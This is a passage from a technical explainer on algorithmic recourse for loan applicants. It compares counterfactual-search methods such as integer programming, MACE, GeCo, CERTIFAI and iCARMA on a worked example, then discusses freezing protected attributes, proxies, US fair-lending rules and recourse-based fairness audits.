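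Suffian and colleagues compared these versions with two existing methods, AR and DiCE. AR is the integer-programming method of Ustun and colleagues, and DiCE returns several different counterfactuals for each person. Suffian and colleagues ran DiCE both with and without the user's ranges. They gave AR the list of features to change but not the ranges, then checked its output against the ranges.

The main experiment used a logistic regression model and 50 test cases from a bank loan dataset. Each numerical range began at the person's current value and extended upward by 20% to 100% of the feature's median absolute deviation. A recommendation counted as feasible if it reversed the decision, passed a statistical test for outliers and met a threshold for following the user's wishes. The table gives the share of cases with a feasible recommendation.

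| Method | Narrowest ranges | Widest ranges | Average of five widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFCE, one feature | 16% | 38% | 26.0% |
| UFCE, two features | 36% | 88% | 59.6% |
| UFCE, three features | 60% | 96% | 82.4% |
| DiCE with ranges | 30% | 56% | 43.2% |
| DiCE without ranges | 8% | 16% | 12.8% |
| AR | 6% | 16% | 12.4% |

The two rows for DiCE are the most informative because the algorithm is the same in both. Giving it the ranges before the search, instead of checking its output afterwards, more than tripled its success rate. But it also lowered the average share of plausible recommendations from 83.2% to 43.2%.

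Suffian and colleagues conclude that UFCE generally beat the other methods at every width. That holds for the versions that change two or three features, but the one-feature version did worse at every width than DiCE with ranges. A single feature often falls short because changing it can't close the gap when every range is narrow, and the applicant with 42 points has to change three.

The ranking stayed the same when Suffian and colleagues drew the upper bounds at random. Over ten rounds, the three-feature version averaged 88.2% and DiCE with ranges averaged 39.2%. A third experiment set ranges at half the median absolute deviation on five datasets, and the three-feature version's advantage varied widely. It averaged 43 feasible recommendations on the bank loans, compared with 20 for DiCE with ranges, but on a dataset of films the averages were 18 and 17. Two of the five datasets describe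 wines and films, so their ranges could not reflect personal circumstances.

The measure of success is also lenient. A recommendation counted as actionable if at least 30% of the features it changed were on the user's list, so it could pass while including changes the user had not offered to make. DFKI, a German AI research center, describes a stricter measure that several other studies use, the share of counterfactuals that satisfy every constraint.

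Suffian and colleagues generated all the ranges by formula and left studies with people to future work, so their results cannot show whether applicants can state accurate bounds. The formula also let numerical features increase but not decrease. Under ranges like these, the applicant with 42 points could not pay off debt or borrow less. The search could recommend only the $4,000 raise, which would take her to 50 points.

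## How search methods enforce the limits

The applicant's score is a simple sum of five features, so a person can find her lowest-cost plan with a calculator. That plan, which stays within her limits, is to earn $4,000 more, pay off $3,000 of debt and borrow $1,000 less, at a cost of 1.1. Real credit models use more features, and in many of them the effect of one feature depends on the values of others, so a program has to do the search. How the program applies the limits determines which models it can handle, whether it finds the lowest-cost plan, and what it means if it finds no plan.

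### Integer programming

Ustun and colleagues' method first lists the permitted changes to each feature. The applicant can raise her income by $0 to $4,000, cut her debt by $0 to $3,000 and reduce the loan by $0 to $5,000, all in steps of $1,000. That makes 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 possible plans. The only permitted change to her credit history and the guarantor is zero, so the method leaves them out of the problem.

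The program represents each choice with an indicator, a variable that can only be 0 or 1. For feature j, v_jk is 1 if the plan uses the k-th change on the list, and u_j is 1 if the plan leaves the feature alone. A change has size a_jk and cost c_jk, and w_j is the feature's weight in the score. The program minimises the total cost, **Σ c_jk v_jk**, under three constraints:

- **u_j + Σ_k v_jk = 1** for every feature, so the plan picks exactly one entry from each list, which may be "no change".
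- **a_j = Σ_k a_jk v_jk** for every feature, which makes a_j the size of the chosen change.
- **Σ_j w_j a_j ≥ 18**, so the changes together add the 18 points she needs.

An integer-programming solver can find the lowest-cost plan without checking every combination. For example, if the applicant's income stays the same, she can gain at most 14 points, which is too few to reach the required 60, so the solver can discard all 24 plans that leave income unchanged. Of the 120 plans, 11 reach 60 points, and the lowest cost among them is 1.1.

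Because the program calculates the cost of every listed change in advance, costs don't have to rise in a straight line. This allows Ustun and colleagues to measure cost in percentiles. In their 2019 experiments, the commercial solver CPLEX took less than 0.1 seconds to find the best plan or prove none existed.

Users can add rules that link features. Suppose the applicant can either pay off debt or borrow less, but not both. The rule is

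**(1 − u_debt) + (1 − u_loan) ≤ 1**

Each bracket equals 1 if the plan changes that feature, so the plan can change at most one of the two. She can then reach at most 59 points, and the solver proves that no plan works. A savings budget is another inequality, which requires the reductions in debt and loan to add up to no more than her savings.

To produce a flipset, the program solves the problem repeatedly, adding a constraint after each solution that bans that exact combination of features. It stops when it has enough alternatives or no other combination works. The applicant's list has only one item, since every plan that works changes income, debt and the loan together. If her brother agreed to be her guarantor, the list would grow to seven items, with costs from 1.1 to 1.5.

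The ban doesn't cover larger combinations, so a later item can contain all the features of an earlier one. In a flipset that Ustun and colleagues generated from credit card data, one option was raising the most recent payment from $0 to $790. Another was raising it to $515 and having one more month with a zero balance. This overlap is useful to someone who can't afford $790.

The result depends on the grid of permitted changes. With steps of $2,000, the applicant can cut her debt by $2,000 but not by $3,000, and her lowest-cost plan has a cost of 1.2 instead of 1.1. With steps of $4,000, she can't reduce her debt at all and gains at most 12 points. The solver would then prove that no plan on the grid works, although some plans off the grid do. Ustun and colleagues show that a fine enough grid avoids both errors. Their version without a grid allows only linear costs.

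A more serious restriction is that the score constraint requires a linear classifier, or a rule-based model that can be rewritten as one. For other models, a program could fit a linear approximation around the applicant's profile and search that. Ustun and colleagues point out that this may find a change that works, but a failed search would no longer prove that none exists.

*Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* describes LiCE, a 2025 method that adds an estimate of each profile's likelihood to the integer program so that the solver can account for plausibility. The solver returns several near-optimal solutions.

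### Satisfiability solving

Decision trees and neural networks don't have a single set of weights to put into the score constraint. In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020) translate the model into logical formulas instead. Their method, MACE, takes the model, the applicant's data, a distance measure and a list of limits as input.

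In a decision tree, each path becomes a clause such as "income is at least 45, debt is below 8, and the decision is approve". Many neural networks consist of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. MACE writes such a unit as

**(output = input and input ≥ 0) or (output = 0 and input < 0)**

The limits are also written as formulas. If x is the original profile and x′ is the altered one, x′_j = x_j freezes feature j, and x′_j ≥ x_j lets it rise but not fall. MACE also requires valid categories and keeps numeric features within the range of the training data. A personal range is written the same way, for example income′ ≤ 44.

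A satisfiability solver then either finds a profile that makes all the formulas true at once or proves that none exists. To find the nearest profile, MACE adds the condition that the distance is at most δ and runs the solver with different values of δ. It begins with an interval that contains the smallest possible distance, tests the midpoint and keeps the half that must contain that distance.

The table shows this search with the applicant's costs instead of distance. Using all of her ranges in full has a cost of 1.5, so the lowest cost is between 0 and 1.5.

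| Cost limit tested | Does a plan exist? | The lowest cost is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | No | 0.75 and 1.5 |
| 1.125 | Yes | 0.75 and 1.125 |
| 0.938 | No | 0.938 and 1.125 |
| 1.031 | No | 1.031 and 1.125 |
| 1.078 | No | 1.078 and 1.125 |
| 1.102 | Yes | 1.078 and 1.102 |

Each test halves the interval. MACE measures distance on a scale from 0 to 1, so ten tests bring it within 0.001 of the best answer and seventeen bring it within 0.00001. Each "no" proves that no permitted plan exists within the tested limit, so after six tests the applicant can be certain that no permitted plan has a cost below 1.078. If the solver finds no solution even without a distance limit, she has no permitted plan.

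To get alternatives, MACE adds a clause that excludes the earlier answers and runs again. Karimi and colleagues show three results for a man whose latest card bill was $370 and whose latest payment was $40:

- a payment of $1,448 and a bill of $368
- a payment of $1,241 and no bill
- a payment of $390, no bill and a graduate degree

The clause only requires each new profile to differ from earlier ones in at least one value, so it allows near-duplicates that a flipset would exclude.

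### The coverage comparison

Karimi and colleagues compared MACE with three other methods on Adult, the credit card data and COMPAS, a dataset used in research on pretrial bail. For each model they took 500 people with a negative prediction. They measured coverage, the share of people for whom a method found a counterfactual with valid data types and values within the range of the training data. This test didn't freeze any features.

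One of the other methods returns the nearest real profile in the dataset that gets the desired prediction. Another, Feature Tweaking, works on decision trees and random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees. It never produced a valid profile, so Karimi and colleagues modified it to move its candidates to valid values before choosing the nearest. They ran Ustun and colleagues' method with two distance measures: L1, which adds up the changes to all features, and L∞, which counts only the largest change.

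| Method | Model | Adult | Credit cards | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | All four types | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nearest real profile | All four types | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Modified Feature Tweaking | Decision tree | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Modified Feature Tweaking | Random forest | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Ustun and colleagues, L1 | Logistic regression | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| Ustun and colleagues, L∞ | Logistic regression | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |

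The 18% mostly reflects the software available at the time, rather than a failure of integer programming. Adult's 12 features become 51 columns in one-hot form because several of them, such as occupation and native country, have many categories. The code Ustun and colleagues had published could still recommend two occupations at once. Karimi and colleagues tried to repair its output by rounding numbers and choosing the most strongly selected category, but the code returned only one counterfactual per person, so they had no alternative if the repaired one was unusable. Ustun and colleagues explain in their paper that the integer program can handle categories with an extra constraint.

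When both methods found an answer for a person, MACE's answer was closer to the person's original features in L1 distance, by about 3% to 5% on Adult, 40% on the credit card data and 10% on COMPAS. The integer program finds the best plan on its grid, so part of the difference probably comes from better values that lie between grid points.

MACE's main drawback is speed. In the 2020 tests, average times per person ranged from 0.2 to 25 seconds for logistic regression, from 1 to 35 seconds for decision trees and from 3 to 108 seconds for random forests, depending on the dataset, the distance measure and the precision. For a neural network with two hidden layers of only ten units each, they ranged from one minute to more than 12 hours. Karimi and colleagues used a general-purpose solver and expected specialized tools for verifying neural networks to be faster.

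### Restricted sampling and genetic search

CERTIFAI and GeCo use genetic algorithms. They generate candidate profiles, run the model on each one, keep the best, and then change and recombine those to gradually improve the group. Both methods need only the model's outputs, so they work with any type of model, including one that a lender rents from another company and can't inspect.

In CERTIFAI, Sharma and colleagues enforce the limits by drawing every value from the set of allowed values for that feature. The search works as follows:

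1. Generate random profiles from the allowed values and keep those that the model approves.
2. Select the profiles closest to the applicant.
3. Change some of their values at random (mutation) and swap values between profiles (crossover).
4. Discard any profile that the model does not approve.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then return the closest profile.

The first step can fail if very few of the allowed profiles lead to approval. Suppose the applicant can raise her income only to $42,000, and the only plan that works takes income, debt and the loan to their limits. If the search draws amounts in whole thousands, it will soon find this plan among the 72 possible combinations. But a search that draws amounts to the cent has almost no chance of hitting all three limits at once, so it could end without a result even though she can get the loan.

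Ruiz-Torrubiano (2024), in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Using Cardinality Constraints*, added a cap on the number of features that CERTIFAI may change. The search penalizes profiles that exceed the cap so heavily that it works as a hard limit. On a medical dataset with five features, CERTIFAI without the cap changed 3.1 features on average. A cap can make advice easier to read, but the search can still suggest impossible changes. With a cap of two, the counterfactual for one 16-year-old patient changed a blood measurement and lowered his age to 15.

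GeCo starts from the applicant's own profile instead of a group of approved ones. Schleich and colleagues reasoned that a useful counterfactual changes only a few features, so the search tries changes to one feature at a time before it combines them. By default it tries 20 values for each feature in the first round and 5 in later rounds, and it keeps the 100 best profiles after each round. It ranks them by a score, where lower is better:

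- **distance** if the model approves the profile
- **distance + 1 + (1 − f)** if it does not, where f is the model's prediction between 0 and 1

Distance is never more than 1, so every approved profile ranks ahead of every rejected one. Among rejected profiles at the same distance, those closer to approval rank higher. The search ends when the top five profiles are all approved and another round has produced no better one.

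GeCo applies the PLAF rules both before and during the search. Beforehand, it fills in the applicant's data and removes forbidden values from each feature's list. During the search, it corrects linked features whenever a change would break a rule.

In the 2021 tests, GeCo averaged less than 0.3 seconds per person for a single decision tree, about 20 times faster than MACE. Schleich and colleagues also wanted to compare the two on random forests, but MACE took an average of 30 minutes per explanation. Karimi and colleagues had reported far shorter times for their own forests, so one published figure is a poor guide to how long MACE will take on another model. GeCo was also 5.6 times faster than a version of CERTIFAI, but that result may not hold for the original because Schleich and colleagues had to write the version themselves and it started from approved profiles in the dataset.

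GeCo's counterfactuals were also closer to the original profiles than MACE's on average. On the credit card data, GeCo's changed 1.27 features and MACE's changed 3.39. This is compatible with MACE's guarantee, because Schleich and colleagues ran MACE at a precision of 0.001, which lets it stop at any answer within that margin of the best one.

GeCo has no such guarantee. In a test with artificial models whose best answers were known, it always found a valid counterfactual at close to the smallest possible distance. But its published algorithm has no stopping rule for an applicant with no permitted plan. A working version therefore needs a limit on the number of rounds, and reaching that limit would not prove that the applicant has no options.

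### Gradient search with masks and projection

If a model's score changes smoothly with its inputs, a program can calculate the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each feature on the score. Gradient search changes the profile slightly in the direction that raises the score, recalculates the gradient and repeats. It usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original profile, as in Wachter and colleagues' formula.

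*ElliCE* keeps this kind of search within the limits by masking and projection. A mask sets the gradient of each frozen feature to zero, so its value never changes. After each step, projection moves any other feature that is outside its range to the nearest permitted value.

In the example below, each step changes a feature, measured in thousands of dollars, by half its weight in the applicant's score. The mask covers her credit history and the guarantor. The example omits the distance penalty to keep the arithmetic simple.

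| Step | Income | Debt | Loan | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 10 | 20 | 42 |
| 1 | 41 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 49 |
| 2 | 42 | 7 | 19 | 56 |
| 3 | 43 | 7 (5.5 before projection) | 18.5 | 58.5 |
| 4 | 44 | 7 | 18 | 61 |

At step 3 the search reduces her debt to $5,500, and projection moves it back to $7,000. One step later she has enough points, at a cost of 1.2. A penalty for distance would push the search toward the plan that has a cost of 1.1.

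Some programs check the limits only after the search. Without projection, the search above reaches 63 points at step 3 and stops, with a debt of $5,500. A program that filters out results that break the limits would discard this result and return no plan. If the program instead resets her debt to $7,000, her score falls to 58.5 and the lender refuses her. In both cases she misses a plan that the search would have found one step later.

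The experiments also support applying the limits during the search. Feature Tweaking stayed at 0% on the Adult dataset even with its candidates corrected, and DiCE did better in the tests by Suffian and colleagues when it had the ranges while searching.

Filtering works better before the search. In its second mode, *ElliCE* removes every training profile that breaks the applicant's limits, then finds the nearest suitable one among the rest. This guarantees a realistic profile, but the search fails if nobody in the data meets all the conditions.

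Gradient search doesn't work directly on categories because there is nothing between renting and owning a home. *ElliCE* temporarily replaces each category with a set of probabilities that add up to 1, such as 70% renting and 30% owning, which the search can adjust gradually. During the search, it draws actual categories from these probabilities and checks whether any of the resulting profiles works.

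The method can also use masks to change fewer features. It runs the search once, ranks the features by the size of their gradients, and then restarts with only the top feature unmasked. If that isn't enough, it unmasks the others one at a time in ranked order. For the applicant, it would try debt alone, which adds 9 points, then debt and income, which add 17, and then all three. This is quick, but adding features in a fixed order can miss a smaller combination of lower-ranked features.

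*ElliCE* was designed mainly to protect applicants against model updates. It approximates the set of models that fit the data almost as well as the current one, then searches for a profile that every model in the approximate set would approve. In an example from the German Credit dataset, the search first recommended changing the applicant's age. With age frozen and a preference for fewer changes, it recommended a smaller loan over a shorter period, which was further from the applicant's original profile than the first recommendation.

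In the 2026 experiments, *ElliCE* took 0.25 to 12 seconds for linear models and 0.6 to 112 seconds for neural networks. These times cover preparation and a whole validation set, so they aren't comparable with the per-person times for MACE and GeCo.

Gradient search can't be used directly on decision trees because their predictions change in jumps. For linear models, *ElliCE* solves a problem with a single best answer. With neural networks, a search can get stuck at a profile where no small change helps, even though a larger change would bring approval, so an applicant may still have options when a search fails.

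### Trained generators

All of these methods begin a new search for each applicant. A lender with thousands of denied applicants could instead train a model once to generate recommendations. Schleich and colleagues tested a version of DiCE that works this way. It was 15.5 times faster than GeCo on average, but it changed 5.3 features per person and its counterfactuals were 4.4 times as far from the original profiles. For the 49-year-old woman with a school education who worked 16 hours a week, its recommendation included changing her sex to male, getting a PhD and working 40 hours a week.

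Generators can respect personal limits if the limits are part of their input. Budde and colleagues took this approach in iCARMA, an extension of an earlier causal method called CARMA. It produces a recommendation in four steps:

1. A trained causal model calculates the applicant's background terms from her data.
2. A neural network called the mask network gives each feature a probability of being part of the plan, then draws a yes or no for each. The applicant's own mask rules out every feature she can't act on.
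3. A second network, the action network, decides how much to change the selected features.
4. The causal model calculates the effects on all the other features.

CARMA applies the same mask to everyone, while iCARMA gives each applicant her own. Her mask would be 1 for income, debt and loan amount, and 0 for credit history and the guarantor. Budde and colleagues train the networks on randomly drawn masks and preferences, so the networks don't need retraining for a new applicant's mask.

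iCARMA also accepts difficulty scores, which it converts into weights for the cost of changing each feature. If s is the score, from 1 for the easiest feature to s_max for the hardest that the person can still change, the weight is

**w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) × ((s − 1) / (s_max − 1))^α**

Suppose the weights run from 1 to 7 and the applicant ranks three features. With α = 1, their weights are 1, 4 and 7. With α = 2, the middle weight falls to 2.5, so only the hardest feature is weighted much more heavily than the others.

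The weights are a soft constraint, so they don't rule out a large raise. Budde and colleagues include an interval for each feature in their definition of what a person can do, but the network takes only a mask and difficulty scores as input. iCARMA could still recommend a raise of $9,000 to the applicant with 42 points. A generator could take personal bounds as input if its training covered enough different bounds.

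Speed is the main reason to accept these weaknesses. On a dataset based on German Credit, a trained iCARMA took about ten minutes to process everyone, while a grid search took more than two hours. But training only makes the networks more likely to produce changes that reverse the decision, so the lender has to run its model on each recommendation before sending it. If the lender replaces that model, it also has to retrain iCARMA.

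*Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, from August 2026, offers more exact control. Its generator is a probabilistic circuit, a type of model that can calculate probabilities exactly. It learns how common different profiles are among people with favorable outcomes. For each applicant, the method multiplies the probability of a profile x′ by

**exp(−δ × total change − ν × number of changed features)**

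and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With δ = 1 and ν = 0, a profile at distance 1 gains a factor of about 7.4 over an equally common profile at distance 3. The method then removes all profiles that change a frozen feature or move a feature in a forbidden direction. It can do this exactly and without retraining, because each of these limits concerns a single feature. The same operation could also enforce a personal range, such as an income between $40,000 and $44,000.

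The method draws profiles at random and discards those that break a causal rule linking features or that the model would reject. It groups the remaining profiles by similarity and returns one from each group. In the experiments, everyone received at least one recommendation within a fixed number of draws. For someone with only one workable combination of values, like the applicant with an income limit of $42,000, the method could use all its draws before finding that combination.

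### Choosing a method

For a linear score like the applicant's, integer programming is the best choice because it is fast and can either find the easiest plan on its grid or prove that the grid contains none. With other models, a lender could first run a fast search such as GeCo and check the result. If that search fails, the lender is justified in telling the applicant that she has no options only after proving it with a method such as MACE or the reachable sets of Kothari and colleagues.

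| Method | Models | Limits it can express | New personal limits without retraining? | Finds the best plan? | Can prove there is none? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programming (Ustun and colleagues) | Linear, and rules rewritten as linear | Ranges, directions, categories, linked rules | Yes | Yes, on its grid | Yes, on its grid |
| MACE | Trees, forests, logistic regression, small neural networks | Any limit written as a logical formula the solver can handle | Yes | Yes, within a chosen precision | Yes |
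| CERTIFAI | Any | Ranges and lists of categories | Yes | No guarantee | No |
| GeCo | Any | Ranges, directions, categories, linked rules that aren't circular | Yes | No guarantee | No |
| *ElliCE*, gradient mode | Linear models and neural networks | Frozen features, ranges, directions | Yes | For linear models | No |
| iCARMA | The model used in training | Frozen features as hard limits, difficulty scores as soft ones | Yes | No guarantee | No |
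| Tractable recourse distributions | Any | Frozen features and directions exactly, linked rules by discarding samples | Yes | No guarantee | No |

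## Excluding protected attributes from the search

All the methods compared above can freeze a feature, so keeping race or marital status out of a recommendation is technically easy. It is harder to decide which attributes should be frozen and to see what freezing them leaves unchanged in a model that uses them.

### Protected and immutable attributes

In US lending, the main list of protected attributes comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its central section, the U.S. Code's *Scope of prohibition*, bars lenders from discriminating against an applicant on the basis of:

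- race, color, religion or national origin
- sex or marital status
- age, if the applicant has the legal capacity to make a contract
- income from a public assistance program
- the good-faith use of rights under federal consumer credit law

This list does not depend on what people can change. It includes marital status, religion and receipt of benefits, which people can change, but not past bankruptcy, which nobody can undo.

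| | The applicant can change it | The applicant cannot change it |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | Marital status, religion, benefit income | Race, national origin |
| Not protected | Debt, loan amount | A past bankruptcy |

A lender needs a separate rule for protected attributes because some of them can be changed. Suppose a model gives a lower score to people who receive public assistance. An applicant could give up the benefit, so a search that froze only immutable features might recommend that she do so to raise her score, even though she would have less money to live on.

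Age is a special case among the protected attributes because the Act lets a lender use it in a scoring system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound", as long as an elderly applicant's age does not count against them. A lawful credit score can therefore use age, and the lender still has to decide how the search should treat it.

### Leaving out, freezing and hiding

A lender can leave an attribute out of the model, freeze it in the search or hide it from the explanation. These operations have different effects, though people often confuse them.

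Suppose the lender in the worked example gives married applicants 6 extra points. The applicant is single, so she still has 42 points, while a married applicant with the same finances has 48. Both need 60. The personal ranges from earlier don't apply here, so the easiest way to gain points is to earn more.

- **Leaving it out of the model:** the lender removes the 6 points. Both applicants now have 42 points and need to earn $9,000 more.
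- **Freezing it in the search:** the score still includes the 6 points. The single applicant needs to earn $9,000 more and the married one $6,000 more.
- **Hiding it from the explanation:** the search can change marital status, but the lender deletes that change before sending the advice. If marrying costs nothing in the search, the cheapest plan is to marry and earn $6,000 more. The applicant sees only the $6,000, earns it, and is refused again with 54 points.

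The single applicant gets the same advice in the first two cases, so she can't tell from it whether being married raises the score. Freezing marital status changes what the lender recommends but doesn't make the model fairer, because the model still scores her lower than a married applicant.

Hiding marital status can also mislead the married applicant. If she earns $6,000 more, she has exactly 60 points, but a divorce would take her back to 54. To guard against this, Ustun and colleagues suggest listing the features that must stay the same or recommending a larger change as a buffer. The lender would have to tell her that the loan depends on her staying married, or tell her to earn $9,000 more instead of $6,000.

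Leaving out or freezing an attribute also does nothing about proxies, other features that carry information about it. The Adult census data has separate columns for sex, marital status and family relationship, and the relationship values include "husband" and "wife". A search that froze only sex and marital status could still propose changing someone's relationship value to "husband". Freezing the relationship column would prevent that, but occupation and working hours also differ between men and women on average. If a lender froze every feature that correlates with a protected attribute, it would have little left to recommend.

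US rules on proxies changed in July 2026. The regulation that implements the Act had since 1977 recognized disparate impact, the principle that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate justification. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, states that the Act does not authorize disparate-impact claims.

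According to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, a lender that deliberately adopts a neutral criterion as a proxy still commits intentional discrimination under the final rule, and the rule does not affect the Fair Housing Act or state law. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over the rule in October. For now, whether an unintentional proxy is legal can depend on the type of loan and the state.

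### How much freezing age changes the answer

Freezing an attribute can make the changes needed in other attributes much larger. Karimi and colleagues noticed that many counterfactuals from MACE, their satisfiability method, changed attributes such as age, race and gender. They measured the effect of freezing age for a random forest trained on the Adult data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

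Researchers found the nearest counterfactual for each of 500 people with a negative prediction. If that counterfactual changed the person's age, the researchers held age fixed and searched again. They repeated the test with three distance measures.

| Distance measure | What it counts | Counterfactuals that changed age | Average increase in distance after freezing age |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | The number of features changed | 13.2% | 9.0% |
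| L1 | The sum of all changes | 20.4% | 100.3% |
| L∞ | Only the largest change | 84.4% | 32.8% |

The increases are averages for only the people whose nearest counterfactual changed their age before age was frozen. With L1, there were 102 such people, and the distance to their nearest counterfactual doubled on average. The other 398 had a nearest counterfactual that left age alone, so freezing it made no difference. Averaged over all 500 people, the increase was about 20%.

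With L∞, a search can alter age without increasing the distance as long as some other feature changes by at least as much, so the 84.4% figure does not mean that age mattered to four times as many people. With L0, many people could replace the change in age with one other change. Of the 66 people affected, 8 needed only a different occupation and 19 needed only different capital gains.

With L1, 7.4% of people received an original counterfactual that was impossible because it made them younger. Banning only decreases in age raised the distance for this group by 61.3% on average.

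Karimi and colleagues ran the same test on the method that returns the nearest real profile from the dataset. With the L1 distance, 92.0% of its counterfactuals changed age, and freezing age raised the distance by 245.7%. These figures are weaker evidence about the model, because the nearest suitable person in a dataset usually has a different age whether or not the model uses age.

The MACE results show that the forest relies on age. Karimi and colleagues add that people often consider such reliance legally and socially unfair. The experiment can't establish whether this reliance is unfair. The forest predicts income, which tends to rise with age for much of a career, and US law allows some uses of age in credit scoring.

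### Testing a model by unfreezing an attribute

Sharma and colleagues use the same comparison as a fairness test. Their method, CERTIFAI, searches once with a protected attribute held fixed and once with it allowed to change. They argue that a person could claim the model is unfair to them if allowing the attribute to change makes the desired outcome easier to get.

The test used 100 people from the Adult data who had an unfavorable prediction, and the paper reports results for three of them. Its fitness score is 1 divided by the distance, so the table converts the scores back to distances.

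| Person | Attribute | Distance when frozen | Distance when free | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | 1.59 | 1.15 | 28% |
| 2 | Gender | 2.44 | 1.61 | 34% |
| 3 | Race | 1.23 | 1.23 | None |

Sharma and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was unfair to the first two people and fair to the third. This inference needs care, because unfreezing any feature gives the search more options and keeps all the old ones, so the best answer can only stay the same or improve. Unfreezing debt would often reduce the distance too, and nobody would call that discrimination. A claim of unfairness should therefore depend on the size of the reduction and on a reason why the attribute should not count.

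In the worked example, the single applicant needs $9,000 more income when marital status is frozen, at a cost of 0.9. If the search can change marital status at no cost, she needs only $6,000 more, at a cost of 0.6. The gap of 0.3 is the cost of the extra $3,000 a year she needs to make up the 6 points she lacks because she is single.

The gap disappears if the search adds too much distance for changing the protected attribute. Suppose marrying adds 0.4 to the distance but reduces the distance from her other changes by only 0.3. The best plan would then be to earn $9,000 more whether or not marital status is frozen, so the test would show no gap, although the score still gives married people 6 extra points. CERTIFAI's default distance also increases when a category changes, so the result for the third person does not prove that the model ignores race. An auditor should set the distance for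 changing the protected attribute to zero.

CERTIFAI's search is partly random, so two runs can also differ by chance, even with the same settings. Repeating each search several times would show how much of a gap is due to chance. Only three of the 100 results are reported, so readers can't tell how common large gaps were.

An auditor who can see the score can run a simpler test by changing marital status and checking whether the score changes. Here it rises from 42 to 48. An auditor who sees only decisions would see no change, because the lender denies both profiles. The paired search can reveal the difference because it measures how far each profile is from approval.

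### Advice and audits need different searches

The lender should hold protected attributes fixed when it searches for changes to recommend to an applicant. If the search can alter those attributes, the other changes in the plan can be too small to get the applicant approved, as with the $6,000 raise that left the applicant with 54 points.

In an audit, the search should be allowed to change protected attributes, because holding them fixed hides evidence that the model uses them. Ustun and colleagues suggest a related test that lists every combination of features that could be changed to reverse a decision. They argue that if a person has 16 ways to get approved and 15 are legally contestable, the model itself may be too.

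If the lender kept the audit internal, the applicant would see only the advice, which looks the same whether or not marriage raises the score. She would benefit from the audit only if someone outside the lender, such as a regulator, ran or checked it.

Even a careful paired search detects only direct use of an attribute. Suppose the lender replaces the marriage points with 6 points for having a joint bank account. Unfreezing marital status would make no difference, but married applicants would probably still receive most of those points. An auditor has to compare groups of people to find such effects.

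### Comparing groups

Sharma and colleagues call their group measure burden. It is the average distance between people in a group and their nearest counterfactuals:

**burden(g) = average of d(x, x′) over the people in group g**

Among all people in the Adult training data with an unfavorable prediction, the burden was higher for Black people and people in the "Other" race category than for the remaining racial groups, so these two groups would have to change more on average to get a favorable prediction.

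A group can have a lower burden even though the model treats it worse. Suppose a lender requires 60 points and denies ten men and ten women who are each 18 points short. Ten other women have exactly 60 points and are approved. If the lender then deducts 2 points from every woman, the first ten women are 20 points short, and the other ten are denied for being 2 points short. The average shortfall among denied women falls from 18 points to 11, while the men's stays at 18. An auditor therefore needs to look at denial rates as well as burden. The auditor also needs validity rates, because people for whom the search finds no plan have no distance to include in the average.

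Ustun and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by matching men and women who had the same actual repayment outcome and a similar predicted risk. They used a logistic regression model trained on German Credit, which has 1,000 applicants. The model left out gender, so a man and a woman with the same other features got the same prediction. The cost of recourse could still differ between matched men and women.

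In a linear model like this one, people with the same predicted risk are equally far from the threshold in points. If reaching it is harder for some of them, the difference must come from which changes are still open to them and how heavily the cost function weights those changes. For example, an applicant with 42 points who already has a guarantor can't gain 12 points by finding one.

The paper also shows the options for one matched pair. The woman's first option was to halve her $7,432 loan, repay it in 25 months instead of 36, increase her checking and savings balances and find a guarantor. The man had to halve his $15,857 loan, shorten it to 32 months, increase his checking balance, find a guarantor, drop his co-applicant and get a job. Although they were matched on risk, he wanted to borrow more than twice as much and was unemployed, so the pair shows how advice can differ but not that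 gender caused the difference.

The model left out gender but still used other sensitive attributes. Age, being single and being a foreign worker all raised the score, and being single raised it as much as 23 extra years of age did. The search held all three fixed, so none of them could appear in the advice.

### Equal recourse and its causal versions

Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, credit Gupta and colleagues with the first study of fairness in recourse itself, in 2019. Gupta's group proposed equalizing recourse between groups. If r(G) is the average distance to approval among denied members of group G, unfairness is the largest difference between any two groups:

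**unfairness = max |r(G₁) − r(G₂)|**

Recourse is fair by this definition if the difference is zero. A lender can include the difference as a penalty when it trains the model.

Equal treatment in predictions does not guarantee equal recourse. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give an example in which two groups have the same average income, but incomes in one group are twice as spread out. The lender approves everyone above the average, which is half of each group, and its decisions are always correct. But denied people in the more spread-out group are on average twice as far below the threshold, so they need twice the raise.

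Von Kügelgen and colleagues account for causal effects between features by replacing distance with the minimum cost of intervention in a causal model. The resulting group measure is still an average, so unfairness to individuals can go undetected if advantages and disadvantages within a group cancel out.

Their individual measure compares each person with a counterfactual twin, the person the causal model predicts they would have been in another group. The twin keeps the same background terms, but every feature that the protected attribute affects can change. Recourse is individually fair if it would cost the twin the same:

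**individual unfairness = max |r(person) − r(twin)|**

Suppose the lender's score contains nothing about sex or marriage, but according to the causal model, the applicant would earn $45,000 instead of $40,000 if she were a man. Her hypothetical male twin has 52 points and needs a $4,000 raise, at a recourse cost of 0.4, while she needs a $9,000 raise, at a recourse cost of 0.9. Changing only a column for sex would reveal no difference, but comparing her with the twin reveals a gap of 0.5.

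Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that recourse is individually fair if the model uses only features that the protected attribute does not affect, and if the same actions are available to the twin and take the same effort. The second condition fails if, for example, a group faces barriers to certain jobs. Their simulations with artificial data show that meeting the first condition can make the model less accurate. The table gives results for logistic regression on one dataset with linear causal effects.

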